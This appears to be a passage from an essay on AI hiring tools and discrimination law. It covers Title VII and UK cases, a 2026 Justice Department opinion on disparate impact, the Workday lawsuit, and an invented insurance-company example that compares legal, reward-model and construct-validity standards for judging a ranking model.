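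Success here means recorded success, so if managers underrate women, a very accurate model has to reproduce most of the gap in their ratings. The employer may gain more by changing the target. In the hospital experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues, the Black share of the highest-ranked patients nearly doubled when illness replaced cost as the target. A court would then have to decide what "equally effective" means, because the model with the better target would look worse if both models were measured against the old one.

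Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examine the search for less discriminatory alternatives in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). Anyone with old records can write a rule that selects exactly the people who turned out well, but it may be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a candidate model must be tested on held-out data, and that even then the law needs a standard of reasonableness as well as a formula. They also prove that finding the best alternative can be computationally very hard. These limits are formally weak, though, so they do not excuse a firm from searching.

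Under Title VII, a rejected applicant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, even though the applicant has neither the model nor the data and the employer or vendor is much better placed to look for one. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires the employer to justify its practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, which usually includes explaining why a less harmful method would not do. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome had asked to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgement. The employer had good reason to test judgement but lost because it could have done so through written answers.

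British claimants do not have to explain why a test disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40 per cent of the white rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the disparity was enough to require the employer to justify the test.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel wants American law to demand much less of employers. On 9 June 2026 it concluded, in response to a question from the EEOC's chair, that the agency's disparate-impact rules were unconstitutional. In its view, an employer needs to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas should be presumed job related. The Office also says an applicant must prove that the practice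 itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost. It considers the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful.

The Office's main reason is that the threat of liability pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group unequally, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its decisions until it selects groups at similar rates. The Office cites New Haven, Connecticut, which gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that doing so was itself unlawful discrimination.

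The Office argues that Title VII can survive only if disparate impact serves as evidence of probable intent. On this reading, a test's unequal results do not suggest a hidden motive if the employer has a plausible business reason for the test, but they might if the employer refuses an alternative that is just as good and costs no more. The Office cites a 2015 housing case, in which the Supreme Court warned against liability based on statistics alone, and a 2026 decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act.

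The concern about quotas is serious. New Haven discarded an exam because of the race of the people who passed. The Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. An employer with a properly validated test has less reason to fear liability over its results, so validation can relieve some of the pressure toward quotas that worries the Office.

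The new standard is also hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the Court struck down a diploma requirement because there was no evidence that it was related to the work. The Office notes that Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect, so the risk of intentional discrimination was high. That description is fair, but the Court wrote that the absence of discriminatory intent does not make such a practice lawful. The 1991 statute also defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burden of persuasion, and Congress passed it partly to reverse a 1989 decision that had moved this burden to workers. A presumption that tests are job related moves much of the burden back to workers.

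Former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden not only intentional discrimination but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in the New Haven case and offers no evidence that the established rules push employers into race-based decisions. They also call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated hiring systems, and warn that the Office's opinion would let employers use inadequately validated AI tools.

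JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying the opinion would "allow businesses to hire based on performance". But an employer can't use a test for that purpose without some evidence that it predicts performance. Under the Office's standard, the employer would have to show only a plausible connection between the test and the job, not that the scores predicted anything. A vendor could point to such a connection for almost any model trained on workplace records.

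The opinion could also discourage employers from looking for less discriminatory models. It describes even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance. Suppose the groups in the hiring example were Black and white applicants. If an employer chose the second model because it selected more Black applicants, rejected white applicants might sue, even though both models found 80 good workers. But an employer that refused to adopt that model could be liable at the last step of a disparate impact claim.

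### Enforcement and the case against Workday

The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts. Private applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. Federal enforcement had largely stopped before the opinion. After a 2025 executive order against disparate impact liability, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

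After the opinion, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, describes that guidance as a set of best practices.

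The EEOC also sent its plan to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review in October (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule. Rescission by the EEOC would not withdraw the Guidelines for the other agencies. It also would not overturn *Albemarle*, so an employer with a vague measure of success could still lose in court.

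The most prominent private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its screening tools. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

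The plaintiffs allege that Workday uses information about employers' existing staff to train its software to recognize desirable applicants, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this. If the allegation is true, the target is partly resemblance to the people employers chose in the past, and an accurate model could repeat any bias in those choices.

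In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's hiring software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That does not answer a disparate impact claim, which concerns rules that never mention the protected trait, though it would be a good answer to a charge of using race or disability directly. The company also said that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

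So far the parties have argued mainly about causation and whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally approved a group claim of age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring broader claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of these people. It also says that the challenged features came from two different companies and that how they work depends on how each customer configures them.

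Workday also says the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applications would therefore end in rejection or silence with or without AI. Comparing how often similar applicants reached an interview at the two groups of employers would be more informative.

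The Justice Department's opinion would not settle the case even if the court found it persuasive. It concerns Title VII and expressly does not address the age discrimination statute. Under that statute, employers already have an easier defence than business necessity, which is that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The disability claim falls under a third statute. Judge Lin will hear the arguments about group treatment on 9 March 2027. If the applicants win on those arguments, they will still have to prove that the software caused a disparity before anyone has to defend its scores as job related.

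## One system judged by three standards

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI assistant to help its recruiters hire claims handlers. The assistant reads the applications for a vacancy, ranks the applicants and writes an assessment of each. The example and its figures are invented.

To train the assistant, the developer showed recruiters pairs of recommendations for the same vacancy, each in favour of a different applicant, and the recruiters chose the one they approved. The developer trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the assistant to write recommendations that the reward model scores highly. On held-out pairs, the reward model gives the approved recommendation the higher score 85 per cent of the time. The assistant also gets 90 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can match résumés to job advertisements.

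In the first month 1,000 people apply, 500 from each of two racial groups. The company interviews the 320 people the assistant ranks highest, 200 from the first group and 120 from the second. The selection rates are 40 and 24 per cent, so the second group's rate is 60 per cent of the first's. When applicants complain, the company cites the 85 per cent figure.

### Business necessity

A rejected applicant sues under Title VII. The ratio of 0.60 is well below four-fifths, and with 500 people in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The company interviews strictly by rank, so the applicant can easily show that the ranking caused the gap. The company must then show that the ranking is job related and consistent with business necessity.

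The 85 per cent figure shows that the reward model can predict which recommendations recruiters like, but not that it can predict which applicants do the work well. Under the Guidelines' technical standards (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003), the company could instead use claims handlers' error rates or length of service, even without a full job analysis, if it could show that these measures matter in its workplace.

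Suppose that after a year the company compares its new employees' scores with their managers' reviews. If the managers read the assistant's assessments first, a very favorable assessment could lead them to write a better review. The Guidelines therefore tell employers to keep selection scores out of the judgments they use to validate those scores.

Even if a careful study that avoids this problem found that people with higher scores make fewer errors, the company could still lose on the stricter reading of business necessity. Judge Mansmann wrote in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999) that evidence that "more is better" does not justify a particular cut-off. One of the transit agency's experts had testified that fitter officers made more arrests at every level of fitness, which would have justified any pass mark. A clerical error had also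 led the agency to hire a woman who failed the run, and it had repeatedly nominated her for awards such as Officer of the Year.

The insurance company would similarly need evidence that people ranked below 320th mostly could not do the job. It might reply that it has time for only 320 interviews and must choose somehow, and a case about a fixed pass mark does not settle that argument. But the EEOC (2024) warns in the Guidelines that evidence good enough for pass-or-fail screening may not be enough for ranking.

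Under the looser reading, which the Office of Legal Counsel favours, the company would probably win without any study. Recruiters are paid to recognise good workers, so their approval is plausibly connected to the job.

The two readings also differ on alternatives. Suppose the company could ask every applicant to process three sample claims, which would find equally good workers and raise the ratio to 0.85, but would cost $12 more per applicant. Under the Guidelines, the company should have looked for such options as part of its validation study. On the Office's reading, the extra $12 would probably defeat the applicant's legal claim, and so would a reasonable doubt about whether the sample claims work as well.

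If the company lost, it would have to validate the ranking against actual work or select people another way. The target could still be poor even if the company won. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), an applicant challenged the same transit agency's policy of rejecting people with criminal convictions. Judge Ambro wrote that the court had reservations about such a policy in the abstract, but ruled for the agency because the applicant offered no evidence to rebut its expert testimony. A court may therefore accept a weak target because its connection to the job is plausible, or because the applicant has no expert to challenge it.

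### Reward-model validation

A developer validating the reward model would want to know whether training against it produces recommendations that recruiters prefer. For this purpose the 85 per cent figure is much better evidence, and it may be close to the best possible. Suppose recruiters share a common view of each pair, but each departs from it independently 15 per cent of the time. Two recruiters would then agree on

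0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

of the pairs. A reward model that always predicted the common view would match an individual recruiter's choice 85 per cent of the time, and no model could do better. But if two recruiters agreed on 95 per cent of pairs, the same reasoning would put the limit at about 97 per cent, and 85 would look mediocre. The developer should therefore report how often recruiters agree.

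The developer also measured the 85 per cent on recommendations written before the assistant's training, so it needs to measure accuracy again on the new ones. Recruiters should compare the new recommendations with the untrained assistant's, without knowing which are which. If the reward model's scores have risen but recruiters don't prefer the new recommendations, the reward model has failed. The developer would then have to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, or stop the assistant's training earlier.

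The unequal selection rates would not count as a failure. Perhaps recruiters pass over people who have worked for small firms they haven't heard of, and more of the second group come from such firms. A reward model that learned this habit would predict the recruiters' choices correctly. One that ignored firms' names would be less accurate, though it might favour better workers. Because the developer treats the ratings as correct, new ratings from the same recruiters would only confirm the habit.

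*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, warns that systems that learn to copy people's informal judgements can be "both too much like human decision makers and too different from them". For example, a program that marks essays by their vocabulary may agree with teachers most of the time, because good writers tend to know more words, but it cannot check whether an essay makes sense. The hiring assistant could likewise copy recruiters' distrust of unfamiliar firms but miss a contradiction in a résumé that any recruiter would notice.

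### Construct validity

Coston and colleagues suggest that developers imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, and decide what they would ask. The insurance company would want to know whether an applicant, once trained, will settle claims correctly and treat customers well, rather than whether a recruiter will approve of a recommendation. Developers would then work out for which people the available data are most likely to differ from the oracle's answer. Applicants from unfamiliar firms are an obvious possibility.

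A simple calculation shows how little the 85 per cent figure contributes here. Suppose the recommendation a recruiter approves is for the better worker 60 per cent of the time, and that the reward model is equally likely to disagree with the recruiter whether the recruiter is right or wrong. The reward model then favours the better worker

0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.57

of the time. Predicting recruiters perfectly would raise this only to 0.60. If recruiters instead chose the better worker 70 per cent of the time, a reward model that was still 85 per cent accurate would reach 0.64. In this example, better ratings help more than better predictions of the ratings.

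To test whether the scores measure ability, the company could compare them with applicants' results on sample claims and with employees' later error rates. It could also rewrite some recommendations in a more confident tone without changing the facts. If their scores rose, the reward model would be partly measuring tone. The benchmark result would help only if someone had shown that models with high scores on it also choose better workers.

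The most direct test of the gap between the groups would compare people with equal scores, as Obermeyer's team did with patients. If employees from the second group made fewer errors than employees from the first group with the same scores, the ranking would be underrating the second group. But the company can observe errors only among people it hires. Coston and colleagues cite earlier research on lending in which a model's disparities looked smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. The company would therefore need to interview a random sample of people below the cutoff and hire some of them.

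If the scores failed these tests, the company would need a new target based on work results.

If they passed, the company might still be doing unnecessary harm. Suppose the assistant correctly identifies who already knows the company's claims software, and fewer people in the second group have worked for insurers that use it. This is a valid measure of a skill the job requires, but a new employee might learn it in two days. Evidence of validity does not show whether excluding people for lacking such a skill is worth it. The Guidelines are more helpful here because they advise employers to avoid selecting for skills that people normally learn in a brief orientation if doing so has an adverse impact.

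### How the standards compare

| | Business necessity | Reward-model validation | Construct validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises tested | Accuracy and target, and part of the comparison premise | Accuracy, and whether the prediction survives training | Mainly target |
| Burden of proof | Applicant proves the disparity and its cause; employer proves job relatedness; applicant proves an alternative | The developer by custom, but usually nobody enforces it | Whoever claims that the score measures ability |
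| Must anyone consider an alternative? | Yes, if the applicant proves one; the Guidelines also tell the employer to look | No, though developers often compare several reward models | No, though comparing rival measures can be useful evidence |
| Does harm to third parties count? | Yes, for applicants in protected groups | Only if it affects the raters' choices | Disputed; for Messick, only if a flaw in the measure causes it |

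In the table, third parties are people other than the company and its recruiters, including the applicants. The looser reading of business necessity would change the second row most, because an applicant would then have to show that the ranking had no plausible connection to the work.

### What an accurate score still owes the applicant

Coston and colleagues propose three minimum criteria for using an algorithm in serious decisions: validity, value alignment and reliability. They put validity first because it is hard to judge whether a system is fair without knowing what it predicts. Value alignment means that the system's goals and behaviour comply with the shared values of the people it affects, which can include privacy and transparency as well as fairness. Reliability means that the system's results stay consistent when different people use it or conditions change.

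The company could test reliability by resubmitting the same applications with the sections of each résumé in a different order. If 60 of the 320 interview places went to different people, those 60 places would have depended on layout. The 85 per cent figure measures how well the reward model ranks finished recommendations, so it can't show whether the assistant would write a different recommendation when the same application is resubmitted.

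Consistency is not enough either. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who chooses a running team by the colour of people's shoes. Even if the coach applies the rule equally to everyone, it is arbitrary because shoe colour doesn't help identify fast runners. American law often lets private companies make arbitrary decisions, but people still expect good reasons when a job or a loan is at stake.

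The hiring assistant writes an assessment of every applicant, but the developer trained it to write what recruiters would approve, so an assessment may give persuasive reasons that don't explain the applicant's rank. A rejected applicant needs to know which facts lowered the ranking. The company could find out by changing one fact at a time in the application and rerunning the assistant.

The applicant also needs a way to correct those facts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software that decided how much home care people with illnesses would get. One question was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no for one person because they were an amputee. A human reviewer could have seen at once that the answer was misleading, but the software had no place for the explanation. An applicant whose résumé shows two years without work might similarly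 want to explain that they were caring for a dying parent.

Even a correct and predictive fact may be a bad reason for a decision. Many American states limit car insurers' use of events such as the death of a spouse or child, although these events can lead to financial trouble and so make a claim more likely. The usual justification is that people should not pay more because of misfortunes they could not control, and this objection applies however accurate the model is.

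Defenders of the assistant can reply that human recruiters often explain less. A rejected applicant may get a form letter or nothing at all, and a recruiter may not know why one résumé seemed better than another. The same recruiter might also decide differently later in the day. The company can run the assistant on thousands of altered résumés to see what affects its rankings.

Having to choose a target can also expose disagreements that people would otherwise leave vague. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities often put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens. This seemed to conflict with the basic aim of housing assistance, and the authorities rarely explained it. To build a model, they would have had to state whom they meant to help.

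But *When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison with a single person's judgement. Organisations rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person. They use rules, records and appeals because people can be biased and often can't explain their decisions. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg similarly argues that organisations require decision-makers to give reasons because people are hard to understand and make mistakes. On this view, recruiters' faults are a reason to keep these protections when a model takes over their work.

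This answer is strongest when the organisation already had such protections. If the insurance company used to let one recruiter reject applications without explanation, applicants lose little when it adopts the assistant, which may treat them more consistently. But an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try another company. If many insurers buy the same assistant, it may make the same mistake about that person everywhere, so the chance to correct it matters more.

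The right amount of protection also depends on the stakes. Banks use models to detect credit card fraud with little chance to appeal, which seems acceptable because American cardholders usually risk losing no more than $50. A job matters far more, but companies often resist adding reviews because they buy such systems to save money. The insurance company could probably afford them. If one in ten of its 680 rejected applicants asked for a 20-minute review, recruiters would spend about 23 hours on reviews, compared with 83 hours if they read all 1,000 applications for five minutes each.
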